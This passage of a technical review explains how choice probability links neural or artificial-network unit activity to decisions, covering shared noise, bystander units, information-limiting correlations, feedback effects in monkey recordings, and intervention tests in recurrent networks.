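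CPs are generally high when the weights favour the patterns of activity in which the units vary together most strongly. Lakshminarasimhan and colleagues simulated 512 neurons and limited the readout to a set number of these patterns, starting with the strongest and using the most accurate weights for each number. With one pattern, choice correlations did not depend on the number of neurons. Adding a second cut the typical choice correlation about tenfold. When weaker patterns dominate the readout, only a small fraction of each neuron's variation affects the decision. Equal weights on a uniformly correlated pool, as in the 1,000-unit example, are a special case of reading only the strongest pattern.

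Training an artificial network could also produce weights that cancel the shared noise. The units that drive the decision may then have CPs close to 0.5, and a search based on CP could miss them.

### When the readout is as accurate as possible

For the most accurate linear readout, the formula becomes simpler. Suppose the task is to distinguish two very similar stimuli. Let $f'_k$ be the change in unit $k$'s average activity for a small change in the stimulus, and let $\mathbf{f}'$ be the list of these values for all units. The best weights are proportional to $\Sigma^{-1}\mathbf{f}'$, where the inverse matrix $\Sigma^{-1}$ discounts noisy units and subtracts noise that units share. Multiplying these weights by $\Sigma$ cancels the inverse and leaves $\mathbf{f}'$, so

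$$C_k = \frac{f'_k / \sqrt{\Sigma_{kk}}}{\sqrt{\mathbf{f}'^\top \Sigma^{-1} \mathbf{f}'}}$$

The numerator is the sensitivity of unit $k$, the change in its average activity relative to its noise. The denominator is the sensitivity of the whole readout. A unit one tenth as sensitive as the whole readout has a choice correlation of 0.1 and a CP of about 0.545, regardless of its weight. In the two-unit example, unit 2 did not respond to the stimulus, so its sensitivity was zero and its CP was 0.5, even though the readout used it.

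The closer the readout is to the best possible one, the more closely ranking units by CP will match ranking them by their sensitivity to the stimulus. In a well-trained network, CP therefore adds little to what the experimenter could learn from the units' responses alone.

The evidence from brains is mixed. Chicharro and colleagues note that experiments, including the original MT study, found higher CPs in more sensitive neurons, as the formula predicts. But in the ventral intraparietal area (VIP) of monkeys judging their direction of self-motion, Lakshminarasimhan and colleagues found choice correlations two to three times larger than predicted. *Sensory and Choice Responses in MT Distinct from Motion Encoding* (2023) compared the weights on MT neurons that best predicted the motion's direction with the weights on the same neurons that best predicted the choice. The two sets should be alike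 if the readout is linear and optimal, but they were only weakly related (r = 0.146). A neuron's sensitivity to the motion was also unrelated to its weight for predicting the choice (r = 0.039).

### If the assumptions fail

The expression for $C_k$ assumes a linear readout. Most artificial networks are not linear, but a smooth network is approximately linear if its activity varies only slightly around its average. Each unit's weight is then the gradient of the decision variable $d$ with respect to that unit's activity, which is how much $d$ changes per small change in the activity.

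With larger variations, CP can miss units completely. Suppose a network multiplies the activities of two independent units that vary symmetrically around zero, and chooses A when the product is positive. Together the units determine every choice, but each has a CP of 0.5 because the network chooses A whether both are positive or both are negative. Wohrer and Machens expect a linear model to give useful estimates of coarse properties, such as how many neurons contribute, even if the real readout is not linear.

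The conversion from $C_k$ to CP requires Gaussian noise, although the expression for $C_k$ does not. The decision variable is often close to Gaussian because it sums many units, but single units in artificial networks may be far from Gaussian, since many are exactly zero on most inputs. For example, a unit that is active only on the 1% of trials with the highest values of $d$ has a choice correlation of 0.27, for which the formula predicts a CP of 0.62. Its true CP is 0.51, because the unit is zero on both trials in nearly all pairs, and those pairs count as ties. Rarely active units therefore tend to rank low by CP, even if they matter a great deal when they are active.

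The standard model also assumes that signals travel only from the units to the decision. Chicharro and colleagues show that the conversion from $C_k$ to CP holds whichever way the influence runs, so the direction cannot be inferred from CP alone. But feedback can make predictions of $C_k$ from the weights and $\Sigma$ inaccurate. According to Wohrer and Machens, feedback proportional to the decision variable is not a problem because the measured $\Sigma$ already includes its effects, but feedback that depends on the final binary choice adds a correlation that the model does not predict. They suggest reducing this problem by using only activity from before the readout.

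That remedy works best if the readout happens at the same moment on every trial. When the timing varies, the relationship between activity and choice spreads out over time and looks weaker at any one moment. The same problem could affect recurrent networks that decide after a variable number of steps.

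## Can shared noise make the wrong units stand out?

Choice correlation depends on shared noise as well as weight, so ranking units by CP can be misleading. A unit that has no effect on the decision can have a high CP, and a unit that the decision depends on can have a CP of exactly 0.5.

### A bystander that outranks a contributor

In a simple example, three units each have a noise variance of 1. Unit A has a weight of 1. Unit B has a weight of 0, but its noise has a correlation of 0.8 with unit A's. Unit C has a weight of 0.3, and its noise is independent of the others. The variance of the decision variable $d$ is 1 + 0.3² = 1.09, so its standard deviation is 1.044. Each unit's choice correlation is its covariance with $d$ divided by 1.044.

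| Unit | Weight | Covariance with $d$ | Choice correlation | CP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 1 | 0.96 | 0.97 |
| B | 0 | 0.8 | 0.77 | 0.86 |
| C | 0.3 | 0.3 | 0.29 | 0.63 |

An experimenter who kept the two units with the highest CPs would keep A and B and discard C, even though changing B never changes the choice. Raising C by 1 adds 0.3 to $d$, which switches the choice on about 11% of trials. B would have a higher CP than C whenever its noise correlation with A exceeded 0.3.

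When many units drive the decision, much weaker correlations have the same effect. Suppose $d$ is the sum of $n$ equally weighted units, and every pair of units has a noise correlation of 0.1, whether or not they belong to this pool. The covariance with $d$ is 1 + 0.1($n$ − 1) for a unit in the pool and 0.1$n$ for a unit outside it. The gap is 0.9 for any $n$, so it shrinks relative to both covariances as $n$ grows.

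| Units in the pool | CP of a pool member | CP of a bystander |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.699 | 0.604 |
| 100 | 0.650 | 0.637 |
| 1,000 | 0.644 | 0.643 |

With 100 units in the pool, an experimenter would need roughly 30,000 trials to have an 80% chance of telling one member from one bystander at the 0.05 level. With 1,000 units, they would need about 3 million. Even these estimates assume that every pair of units has exactly the same noise correlation. In the pool of 1,000, a bystander whose correlation with the members is 0.101 instead of 0.1 has a higher CP than they do. CP might still help find a large group that contains the deciding units, but it can't pick them out within the group.

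### Why bystanders are likely to be common

Parker calls a neuron of this kind an "innocent bystander" and argues that the brain's wiring makes such neurons hard to avoid. Before an animal learns an experimenter's task, development and past experience have linked its neurons into small groups, which he calls micro-pools. In his model, learning the task recruits whole micro-pools instead of individual neurons. Some neurons in a micro-pool are useful for the judgment, and the rest are recruited because they are connected to the useful ones. Practice may gradually change the membership, but Parker expects some irrelevant neurons to remain.

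In a small simulation, 40 model neurons had correlated noise, and only one of them also had a choice-related signal added. The other 39 still acquired choice probabilities that differed from 0.5. The simulation shows how a choice signal can spread, but not how often this happens in the cortex.

Parker also describes an experiment by Krug and colleagues that points to real cases. Monkeys judged which way a three-dimensional figure was rotating, using the small differences between the two eyes' images that signal depth. Some MT neurons had reliable CPs in this task. The researchers then tested the same neurons with patterns whose contrast was reversed between the eyes, so that a bright dot in one eye's image matched a dark dot in the other's. Changing the depth signal in these patterns changed the firing of some neurons with reliable CPs, but it did not coherently change perceived depth. So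 a change in the firing of a neuron with a high CP doesn't necessarily change what the animal sees. This doesn't prove that those neurons had zero weight, because other neurons could have responded to the reversed patterns in a way that cancelled their effect.

### A contributor with a CP of 0.5

The earlier two-unit example included a unit that removed noise from the decision and had a CP of 0.5. With stronger shared noise, a great deal can depend on such a unit. Let unit A have a weight of 1 and unit B a weight of −0.8, with a noise correlation of 0.8 between them. The covariance of B with $d$ is 0.8 − 0.8 = 0, so its CP is exactly 0.5. The variance of $d$ is

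$$1^2 + 0.8^2 - 2 \times 0.8 \times 0.8 = 0.36,$$

so its standard deviation is 0.6. Without B it would be 1.

Suppose that A's average activity is 0.5 above the threshold for one stimulus and 0.5 below it for the other, and that B does not respond to the stimulus. A readout of A alone would be correct on 69% of trials, while the readout that also uses B is correct on 80%. A search based on CP would miss B, and so would a search for units that respond to the stimulus.

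CP can also have the wrong sign. If B's weight is −0.5 instead of −0.8, the noise B shares with A outweighs B's own effect on $d$, so B's covariance with $d$ is 0.3 and its CP is 0.70. An experimenter would conclude that B's activity favours the choice it correlates with, but raising B's activity pushes $d$ towards the other choice.

Whether a decision uses this kind of subtraction depends on how the noise is arranged. *Strong, but not weak, noise correlations are beneficial for population coding* (Mahuas, Buffet and colleagues, 2024) shows that a positive noise correlation increases the noise in the sum of two neurons' activities but reduces it in their difference. In the paper's recordings from rat retinas, shared noise reduced the information that pairs of cells carried about a flickering checkerboard but increased it for moving disks.

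Cortical recordings also include examples of both cases. Romo and colleagues (2003) found neurons with opposite preferences in the second somatosensory cortex, an area involved in touch, whose noise was positively correlated, so subtracting one neuron's response from the other's improved the signal. Gu and colleagues discuss that result in their reply to a reviewer. In their own recordings, they consistently found negative noise correlations between oppositely tuned neurons, so subtraction would not bring this benefit.

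Two neurons with opposite preferences are still correlated with the choice when a readout subtracts one from the other. With weights of 1 and −1 and independent noise, each has a CP of 0.83. If their noise correlation is 0.8, each CP falls to 0.64, even though the two neurons still determine every choice.

### Do CPs reflect anything besides shared noise?

Some neuroscientists have gone further and argued that CPs may depend only on how neurons are correlated and reveal nothing about how the brain reads them. Gu and colleagues tested this view using an odd pattern of CPs in the dorsal medial superior temporal area (MSTd), where neurons respond to the direction of self-motion. Monkeys judged whether they were heading left or right of straight ahead. They relied on visual motion alone in some trials, on physical movement alone (which the vestibular organs of the inner ear detect) in others,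 and on both in the rest.

*Congruent* cells prefer the same heading whether the cue is vestibular (physical movement) or visual. *Opposite* cells prefer opposite headings for the two cues, such as rightward physical movement but leftward visual motion. Congruent cells had CPs above 0.5 with either cue, while opposite cells tended to have CPs above 0.5 on vestibular trials and below 0.5 on visual trials. Extra firing in the example cell would therefore go with "right" choices on both kinds of trial, even though the cell prefers leftward visual motion.

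Gu and colleagues built two models that could explain this, each with 500 congruent and 500 opposite cells. A decoder used the activity of the whole population to calculate how likely each heading was, then chose the side with the greater total likelihood.

In the *pure-correlation* model, the decoder ignores opposite cells, which get their CPs by sharing noise with congruent cells that have the same vestibular preference. In the *selective-decoding* model, the decoder gives opposite cells weight and always treats their firing as evidence for their vestibular preference, even on visual trials. Noise correlations in this model depend equally on how similarly two cells are tuned in each sense. A congruent and an opposite cell with the same preference in one sense have opposite preferences in the other, so the two effects cancel and the cells share no noise.

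Both models reproduced the odd pattern. The researchers also tried a hybrid, in which the decoder gave weight to the opposite cells and these cells also shared noise with congruent cells according to their vestibular preferences. Its CPs looked much like those of the pure-correlation model. This is discouraging for anyone hoping to infer weights from CPs, because once the two groups shared noise, the CPs gave little indication of whether the decoder used the opposite cells.

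Gu and colleagues rebuilt the two main models from recordings to decide between them. They drew 1,000 model neurons, with repeats, from 129 recorded MSTd neurons and fitted the noise correlations to 127 pairs of neurons recorded together. The readout index set how much weight the opposite cells received, and at a value of 1 all cells had equal weight. Three comparisons favoured selective decoding.

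In the recorded pairs, noise correlation increased with the similarity of the two cells' vestibular preferences (coefficient 0.12) and visual preferences (0.09). This model fitted significantly better than one with vestibular similarity alone (p = 0.0003). For a perfectly tuned congruent cell and opposite cell with the same vestibular preference, the fitted correlation is only 0.12 − 0.09 = 0.03, compared with 0.21 for two congruent cells with the same preferences. An opposite cell that isn't used in the decision would therefore have little shared noise to give it a CP.

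When the monkeys had both cues, the CPs of real opposite cells formed a single cluster around 0.5. Both models gave an average CP close to 0.5, but the pure-correlation model split the cells into two clusters, one above 0.5 and one below. The standard deviation of the CPs was 0.13 in that model and 0.06 in the selective-decoding model. The selective-decoding model also more closely matched the real correlation between a neuron's CP and its threshold (more sensitive neurons have lower thresholds). This correlation was −0.65 in the recordings, −0.67 with selective decoding and −0.41 with pure correlation.

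**Accuracy.** The table gives the heading angle needed to reach a fixed level of accuracy, so smaller values are better.

| | Vestibular | Visual | Both cues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Monkeys | 2.03° | 2.12° | 1.44° |
| Pure-correlation model | 2.16° | 1.24° | 1.10° |
| Selective-decoding model | 2.33° | 2.40° | 1.58° |

The monkeys performed about equally well with either cue, but the pure-correlation model performed much better with the visual cue. Giving more weight to opposite cells makes visual judgments worse, because the decoder counts those cells' activity as evidence against their visual preference. A readout index of about 0.5 made the model's thresholds for the two cues similar and also produced CPs like those in the recordings.

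The way the brain uses these cells harms visual judgments, but Gu and colleagues suggest that it helps the animal judge its heading when other objects are moving in the scene.

In the published peer review of Gu and colleagues, one reviewer pointed out that only 10 of the recorded pairs combined a congruent cell with an opposite one, that the selective-decoding model had an extra adjustable parameter, and that the comparison assumed a simple feedforward decision. The reviewer also found it unsurprising that both noise and weights contribute to CPs. In response, the researchers added the test on all 127 pairs and varied the main parameters of both models. The two clusters persisted in the pure-correlation model even when shared noise was much weaker than in the recordings. In the selective-decoding model, they appeared only at readout indices of 0.8 or more, values that did not fit the monkeys'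 accuracy.

These additions answer the first two objections reasonably well, and the case that opposite cells have some weight is good. It counts against the view that CPs reflect only correlated noise. But both models explained the CPs on single-cue trials, so the researchers also needed paired recordings, a condition that combined the cues, and the monkeys' accuracy to make this case. Their conclusion is also about the average weight of a large group of cells, not the weight of any one cell.

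### Noise that looks like a change in the stimulus

One form of shared noise almost completely hides the weights. Suppose that, on each trial, noise in the eye slightly shifts the direction of motion it signals to the brain. Every later neuron then responds as if the dots had moved in that shifted direction. Averaging over more neurons can't remove the error, because they all share it.

*Information-limiting correlations* (2014) identified the mathematical form of this noise. It adds to the covariance of two units an amount proportional to the product of their responses to a small change in the stimulus. With $f'_k$ again standing for the change in unit $k$'s average activity per unit change in the stimulus, the noise covariance matrix becomes

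$$\Sigma = \Sigma_0 + \varepsilon\, \mathbf{f}' \mathbf{f}'^\top$$

where $\varepsilon$ is the variance of the apparent change in the stimulus, and $\Sigma_0$ contains all the other noise.

If we measure $d$ in the same units as the stimulus, a change of 1 in the stimulus changes $d$ by 1 on average, so the products $w_k f'_k$ add up to 1. The covariance of unit $k$ with $d$ is then

$$\mathrm{cov}(r_k, d) = (\Sigma_0 \mathbf{w})_k + \varepsilon f'_k$$

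The unit's own weight appears only in the first term. In a large population, a readout that averages over many units can make that term very small. The variance of $d$ is then close to $\varepsilon$, which leaves

$$C_k \approx \sqrt{\varepsilon}\; \frac{f'_k}{\sqrt{\Sigma_{kk}}}$$

The choice correlation no longer depends on the unit's weight, only on its sensitivity. For example, suppose $\varepsilon$ shifts the apparent direction of motion with a standard deviation of 1°. A bystander whose average activity changes by 0.2 standard deviations per degree has a CP of about 0.59. A unit that contributes to the decision but is half as sensitive has a CP of about 0.545.

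The previous section showed that CPs follow sensitivity when the linear readout is the most accurate one, but here they can do so even when the weights are far from the best ones. Lakshminarasimhan and colleagues point out that, when this noise dominates, many different sets of weights extract almost the same information. A close match between CP and sensitivity is therefore compatible with many readouts, including ones that ignore most of the sensitive units.

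Area VIP may be a real example. *How Can Single Sensory Neurons Predict Behavior?* (Pitkow et al., 2015) reports that VIP's large choice correlations are consistent with information-limiting noise, although the area does not appear to influence behaviour.

Measuring how much of this noise brains contain has been hard because it is probably weak compared with other shared noise. Le and Wei (2026), in *Split-trial analysis reveals the information capacity of neural population codes*, estimate the amount by splitting the recorded neurons into two halves and decoding the stimulus separately from each. Noise private to one half causes errors unrelated to those in the other half, so the covariance between the two sets of errors estimates $\varepsilon$.

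In the system that tracks head direction in mice, the information-limiting noise had an estimated standard deviation of about 8°. The estimate was about 0.8° for the orientation of a visual pattern in the mouse primary visual cortex, where earlier studies had disagreed about whether such noise exists. The editors of the journal *eLife* judged the evidence for the method's robustness incomplete and asked for more tests of its possible bias and its performance with different numbers of trials and neurons.

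An experimenter could apply the same test to an artificial network by splitting a layer in half and training a separate readout on each half. If the two readouts' errors are strongly correlated at a fixed stimulus, CPs in that layer may mostly reflect sensitivity.

### Inherited noise in artificial networks

Lakshminarasimhan and colleagues attribute information-limiting noise in the cortex partly to wiring, because cortical neurons receive their input from a smaller population of neurons and inherit the noise in that input along with the signal. Kanitscheider, Coen Cagli and Pouget, in *Origin of information-limiting noise correlations*, likewise conclude that noise at the sensory periphery could strongly affect cortical activity.

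The same thing happens in artificial networks because each unit typically computes its activity from a weighted sum of activities in an earlier layer. When an upstream unit varies, every unit that receives input from it varies too. If one upstream unit accounts for 80% of the variance in both A and B, pushes them in the same direction, and the rest of their variance is independent, their noise correlation is 0.8. This reproduces the bystander example with no connection between A and B and no route from B to the output.

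Narrow layers make such correlations unavoidable. Suppose a layer of 1,000 linear units receives all its variation from ten upstream units. With only ten independent sources of noise, the root-mean-square noise correlation between pairs must be at least 0.31. If the units combine the ten sources in random proportions, a typical bystander has a choice correlation of about 0.32 or −0.32, which means a CP of about 0.64 or 0.36. With 1,000 upstream sources instead of ten, a typical bystander's CP would be about 0.51 or 0.49. Nonlinear units would change these numbers but would still carry the upstream noise.

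Inherited noise can also raise CPs in later layers. If an early unit drives the decision, later units that receive its signal can have high CPs even when its effect on the decision doesn't pass through them. In a transformer, the type of network behind most language models, this can happen across many layers because each layer adds its output to a running sum that all later layers receive as input.

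In the moving-dots task, the stimulus can supply information-limiting noise. When the random placement of the dots adds some leftward motion, every unit that tracks motion will tend to respond to it. In the network trained by Wispinski and colleagues, that would include most of the units in the early layer. If this chance motion also affects the network's answers, the CPs of these units should differ from 0.5 in proportion to their sensitivity, even for any units that don't affect the answer.

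## Does the activity cause the choice or result from it?

In most of the calculations so far, signals travel only from the units to the decision. Brains also have many connections that run back from decision-related areas to sensory areas, and recurrent artificial networks can learn similar ones. A unit that receives a signal from the decision will predict the choice even if the unit doesn't influence it.

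### How feedback creates a CP

Take a bystander whose noise is independent of every other unit's and has a standard deviation of $\sigma$. When the network settles on choice A, feedback raises the bystander's activity by $0.3\sigma$. When it settles on B, feedback lowers the activity by the same amount. The averages for the two choices now differ by $0.6\sigma$, and the difference between one A trial and one B trial has a standard deviation of $\sqrt{2}\,\sigma$, so

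$$\mathrm{CP} = \Phi\!\left(\frac{0.6}{\sqrt{2}}\right) \approx 0.66$$

where $\Phi(x)$ is the probability that a standard normal variable falls below $x$. A shift of only $0.09\sigma$ each way would give 0.55, the average in MT.

Suppose the trial has four equal periods with independent noise, and the decision is complete before the last one begins. If all the feedback arrives in the last period, CP is 0.5 in each of the first three periods and 0.80 in the last, which contains only a quarter of the trial's noise variance. CP for the whole trial is still 0.66.

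Choice probability alone cannot show whether activity causes the choice or results from it, however many trials there are. Macke and Nienborg explain in *Choice (-history) correlations in sensory cortex* (2019) that finding out requires an intervention or additional knowledge, such as when during the trial the animal used the evidence.

### Comparing CP with the use of evidence

Nienborg and Cumming (2009), in *Decision-related activity in sensory neurons reflects more than a neuron's causal effect*, found a way to measure that timing. Two monkeys judged whether a patch of dots was nearer or farther than its surround. The patch's depth changed at random on every video frame, 96 times a second, for two seconds. They averaged the depths that came before "near" choices and subtracted the average before "far" choices. This difference, called a psychophysical kernel, shows how strongly the evidence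 at each moment influenced the choice.

The kernel shrank over the trial, so the monkeys relied mainly on what they saw early. If CP reflected only the neurons' influence on the decision, it should have shrunk too. The researchers recorded 76 neurons in the visual area V2, and in the 57 with a CP above 0.5, the average CP levelled off after about half a second and did not shrink.

Reward size provided another test. When the reward was large, the monkeys relied more on the stimulus, which should have strengthened the link between sensory neurons and choices, but the neurons' CPs were lower on these trials (p < 0.006). Nienborg and Cumming suggest that the monkeys began each trial with an expectation that affected both the neurons and the choice, and that this expectation mattered less when they paid closer attention to the stimulus. The neurons also responded about 16% more strongly to the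 same depths on trials that ended in their preferred choice, a change in gain that attention typically produces.

These results make it very unlikely that CP in V2 reflects only the neurons' influence on the choice, but they don't prove that feedback is responsible. Nienborg and Cumming acknowledge that the results might also be explained by neurons that don't affect the decision but share noise with those that do. Slow noise could account for part of the timing result. If a neuron's firing is high throughout a trial and the decision uses only the early part, the late part will still correlate with the choice. Slow noise would not explain the effect of reward.

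*Sensory and Choice Responses in MT Distinct from Motion Encoding* describes a stronger test, in which the experimenters changed when the monkeys used the evidence. Each stimulus was a series of seven short pulses of motion. In some sessions the motion was equally strong throughout on average, in others weak at the start, and in others weak at the end. The monkeys relied on the late pulses when those had the stronger motion, and on the early pulses otherwise. In all three conditions, CP for a weighted combination of MT neurons was highest after the pulses that had influenced the choice most. It also rose above 0.7 after the motion had ended, while the monkey waited to respond. Noise in the response to the motion can't easily explain a CP that high with no motion on the screen.

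### An early component and a late one

A neuron's CP can reflect both its effect on the choice and the choice's effect on it. A simulated network of spiking neurons shows how these effects might combine. Its sensory stage has two groups of neurons that prefer opposite directions of motion. Each group excites a matching group in a decision stage. The two decision groups compete with each other and send weaker excitation back to the sensory stage.

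Once one decision group is clearly ahead, noise in the sensory stage rarely reverses the outcome. Without the feedback connections, choice probability (CP) therefore rises quickly and then falls towards 0.5. With feedback but without the shared noise that travels up from the sensory stage, CP rises slowly and levels off as the decision forms. With both, the falling and rising parts add up to a roughly constant CP, even though the network relies mainly on early evidence.

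Recordings from MT during the moving-dots task fit this division. Showing the same dots on every trial removes one source of shared variation, so it should lower the early component and leave the late one unchanged. In the first second, average CP was 0.512 with repeated dots and 0.532 with fresh dots (p = 0.02). In the next second, it was 0.533 with repeated dots and 0.529 with fresh dots. Britten and colleagues had not detected this difference in a smaller comparison.

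In the simulated network, sensory activity can be both a result of the developing decision and a cause of the final one. Feedback that arrives while the decision is still forming changes the sensory activity, which then pushes the decision further in the same direction. Stronger feedback made the network less likely to reverse a developing decision but also less accurate, because the network gave less weight to late evidence.

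### Choice signals that don't match the stimulus

In a simple feedforward readout, a neuron that prefers rightward motion should fire more before "right" choices. *Decoupled choice-driven and stimulus-related activity in parietal neurons* tested this by separating heading signals from choice signals in 307 newly recorded neurons in area VIP and 182 in area MSTd, along with older recordings from both areas.

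Heading signals were stronger than choice signals in MSTd but weaker in VIP. A VIP neuron's preferred heading barely predicted which choice it would fire more for, even when the preferred heading was measured in separate trials that required no choice. VIP's choice signals also stayed high after the movement ended. Earlier experiments had found that silencing MSTd impaired the monkeys' judgments, but silencing VIP did not. Together, these findings make feedback the most likely source of much of the choice signal in VIP.

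They also limit the role of information-limiting noise, another possible explanation for VIP's large choice correlations. Noise that mimics a change in the stimulus shifts each neuron's activity according to its stimulus preference, so it can't explain choice signals that don't follow those preferences.

The evidence from MSTd is less clear. Choice signals there tended to follow each neuron's preference for physical movement (its vestibular preference), even when the monkey had only visual cues. This agrees with the selective-decoding model of Gu and colleagues, in which the brain treats the firing of "opposite" cells as evidence for their vestibular preference. But in a later experiment discussed by Macke and Nienborg, Yu and Gu electrically stimulated sites in the medial superior temporal area, which includes MSTd, while monkeys used visual cues. At some sites, the neurons fired less before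 choices of their preferred visual heading. Under selective decoding, stimulating these sites should push choices away from that heading, but it pushed them towards it.

If the cells at those sites were opposite cells, the experiment contradicts selective decoding, and the cells' CP had the opposite sign from their effect on the choice. Yu and Gu did not test the sites with physical movement, so it remains an assumption that these were opposite cells. Electrical stimulation also excites many neurons around the electrode, not just the ones whose CP the researchers measured.

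The average CP across a whole area can even fall below 0.5. In *Dissociation of Choice Formation and Choice-Correlated Activity in Macaque Visual Cortex*, Goris, Ziemba and colleagues trained two monkeys to judge whether a striped pattern was tilted clockwise or anticlockwise from a reference angle. They recorded from V1, the first visual area of the cortex, and from V2. Both monkeys performed well and had neurons that were highly sensitive to the tilt. In one monkey, average CP was 0.50 in V1 and 0.51 in V2. In the other it was 0.46 and 0.44, so its neurons tended to fire less before the choice they should have supported.

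The negative signal appeared about 250 milliseconds after the pattern did, and it reached V2 before V1, whereas visual input reaches V1 first. It was also stronger in neurons whose firing increased in anticipation of the pattern. Goris and colleagues conclude that the monkey probably made its decision early and then suppressed the neurons that had supported it. A search based on CP would have found nothing in one animal and assigned the wrong sign to many neurons in the other.

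Feedback might also keep the choice separate from the stimulus, which would let MT carry the choice without disturbing its information about the motion. In *Stimulus-choice (mis)alignment in primate area MT*, Zhao, Yates and colleagues (2020) analyzed 14 sessions with simultaneous recordings from at least ten MT neurons. They found the pattern of activity that changed with the motion, then looked for choice signals in patterns at right angles to it. Those patterns held much of the choice information, which built up slowly. The slow build-up makes feedback the more likely explanation, though a poor readout that picked up irrelevant noise could produce the same arrangement.

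### Why send a decision back?

Haefner, Berkes and Fiser (2018), in *The implications of perception as probabilistic inference for correlated neural variability*, argue that feedback helps the brain interpret uncertain input. In their account, a sensory neuron represents how strongly the brain believes that a feature is present, based on both the current image and expectations. If an animal starts to think that a noisy image contains a vertical pattern, neurons that represent vertical lines become more active, even if the image contains no pattern.

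This makes CP grow during the trial as the belief becomes firmer. It also increases noise correlations between neurons that support the same answer, compared with those between neurons that support opposite answers. When the input is weak, the belief reinforces itself, so early evidence counts more than late evidence. The account therefore explains both the falling kernel and the sustained CP that Nienborg and Cumming observed.

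The theory also predicts that practice should make sensory neurons more redundant, because they share their inferences. A common view is that practice makes them less redundant, so that they waste less capacity on repeating one another. Liu, Pletenev and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Task learning increases information redundancy of neural responses in macaque visual cortex* by recording from area V4 while two monkeys each learned two orientation tasks over several weeks.

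They estimated how precisely a linear readout of the recorded neurons could distinguish the two orientations. They then shuffled the trials separately for each neuron, which removes noise correlations, and repeated the estimate. Redundancy is the amount by which the shuffled estimate exceeds the original one.

Redundancy started near zero and increased in all four combinations of monkey and task. By the end of training, about half of the information in the average neuron was redundant. The increase did not appear consistently when the same neurons responded to the patterns on the same days but the monkeys had no task, which is evidence against a permanent change in the wiring from the eye to V4. Redundancy also grew within single trials late in training, although in one case only during the first 450 milliseconds.

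The information available from the unshuffled responses increased in three of the four cases, so the neurons did not become redundant by losing information. These recordings support the shared-beliefs explanation over the view that learning reduces redundancy, but they don't show which pathway spreads the information. The experiment also measured redundancy rather than CP. If the shared-beliefs explanation is right, training on a task will spread decision-related signals to more neurons, including some that the decision doesn't use.

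The account does not explain every result. It predicts that feedback will make the sensory neurons respond as if the stimulus had changed to match the belief. The choice signals that Zhao and colleagues found mostly did not fit that pattern, and those that Goris and colleagues found in their monkey had the sign opposite to the prediction.

### The evidence for a feedforward component

Sensory neurons may still influence the choice. Macke and Nienborg note that the group that discovered CP in MT had already shown that electrically stimulating MT neurons biases a monkey's choice towards the direction those neurons prefer. It is still unclear how much of the CP in MT comes from that influence.

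Some CPs appear too early for feedback to explain them easily. *Neuronal and Behavioral Responses to Naturalistic Texture Images in Macaque Monkeys* reports that, in one monkey, CP in V2 appeared early and stayed roughly constant, while the time course in V1 suggested feedback. In humans, *Readout and delayed transmission of initial afferent V1 activity* reports a CP in the C1, the first visual cortex response that scalp electrodes can detect. The effect may be limited to trials with certain reaction times, and a machine-learning analysis of the same data did not find it.

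*Reassessing Choice Probability* (Pletenev, Born and colleagues, 2026) combined 150 CP estimates from 59 studies of macaques. More sensitive neurons had higher CPs, both within and across studies, and differences in sensitivity accounted for much of the apparent disagreement between studies. An efficient feedforward readout would produce this relationship, but so would feedback that imitates a change in the stimulus, because such feedback affects each neuron in proportion to its response to the stimulus. The meta-analysis suggests that CP is more orderly than many researchers had thought, but it does not establish whether the activity causes the choice or results from it.

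Hou, Laamerad and colleagues (2026) tried to separate the two components in *Distinct sources of decision-related signals in visual cortex* by injecting a drug that stops neurons from firing. Cells that don't fire can't influence the decision, but an electrode can still record the local field potential, an electrical signal that partly reflects the input to an area. The researchers calculated CP from the strength of this signal at different frequencies, in MT or V4 of four monkeys.

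| Frequency band | CP before the drug | CP after the drug |
|---|---|---|
| 30–70 Hz | 0.526 | 0.521 |
| 70–150 Hz | 0.521 | 0.501 |

The CP that survived in the lower band can't come from the silenced neurons' influence on the choice. It must reflect input from elsewhere, either feedback or signals shared with neurons that were still firing. The loss of CP in the higher band is harder to interpret. Hou and colleagues see it as a sign of feedforward influence, but activity at these frequencies closely follows the firing of nearby neurons, so the drug would also have removed any CP caused by feedback to those neurons.

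### Testing the direction in an artificial network

A feedforward network that runs once per input has no feedback, so units in its early layers can't receive a signal from the decision. But a unit in a late layer can hold a copy of a decision that earlier layers have effectively made. Recurrent networks allow feedback, as do language models that take their own previous output as input.

Suppose a recurrent network has sensory units with activities $\mathbf{s}_t$ and decision units with activities $\mathbf{m}_t$ at step $t$. The sensory units update according to

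$$\mathbf{s}_{t+1} = g(W\mathbf{s}_t + F\mathbf{m}_t + \mathbf{x}_t)$$

where $\mathbf{x}_t$ is the input, $W$ contains the connections among sensory units, $F$ contains the feedback connections and $g$ is the network's nonlinear function. Setting every entry of $F$ to zero removes the feedback exactly, which no drug or lesion can do in a brain. The experimenter can then rerun the same trials with the same inputs and random noise, and compare the CPs.

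Removing the feedback also removes its average effect, which may push the sensory units into a range of activity they never normally reach. A gentler method replaces $F\mathbf{m}_t$ with its average over all trials with the same stimulus, calculated separately for each step. The sensory units still receive the average feedback, but it no longer carries information about the current choice. In the bystander example, this would lower CP from 0.66 to 0.5.

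A CP that remains after averaging the feedback may still come from shared noise, so the experimenter also needs to change the unit's activity directly at different times in the trial. Suppose the decision uses a unit only in the first quarter of the trial, when its choice correlation is 0.2 and its CP is 0.59. In the last quarter, feedback shifts the unit's activity up or down by 0.3 standard deviations depending on the choice, which gives a CP of 0.66. If noise in the two periods is independent, averaging the feedback lowers the late CP to 0.5 and leaves the early CP at 0.59. A small change to the unit's activity affects the decision variable early in the trial but not late, so measuring CP only at its peak would miss the period when the unit influences the decision.

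Many recurrent networks have no separate decision stage, so there may be no obvious feedback connections to cut. The experimenter can instead treat each time step as a separate layer, so that every influence runs forward from one step to the next. The gradient of the final decision variable with respect to a unit's activity at step $t$ then gives the effect of a small change in that activity through all later paths. If a unit has a high CP at steps where this gradient is close to zero, small changes in its activity at those steps are not driving the choice.

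Cutting feedback can also change the network's decisions. A network that normally uses the loop to decide may make different choices without it, or choose one answer far more often. The experimenter should therefore check accuracy and the balance of choices in both versions, and adjust the stimulus if necessary. Otherwise a drop in CP is hard to interpret, because the two values would come from networks that decide in different ways.

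## Where does trial-to-trial variability come from in an artificial network?

A unit's CP can differ from 0.5 only if its activity varies between trials with the same stimulus. The activity of neurons in a brain always varies this way, but in an artificial network the variation must come from a specific source, such as the random selection of an answer or noise added by the designer. CP measures something different for each source.

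### Most networks repeat themselves exactly

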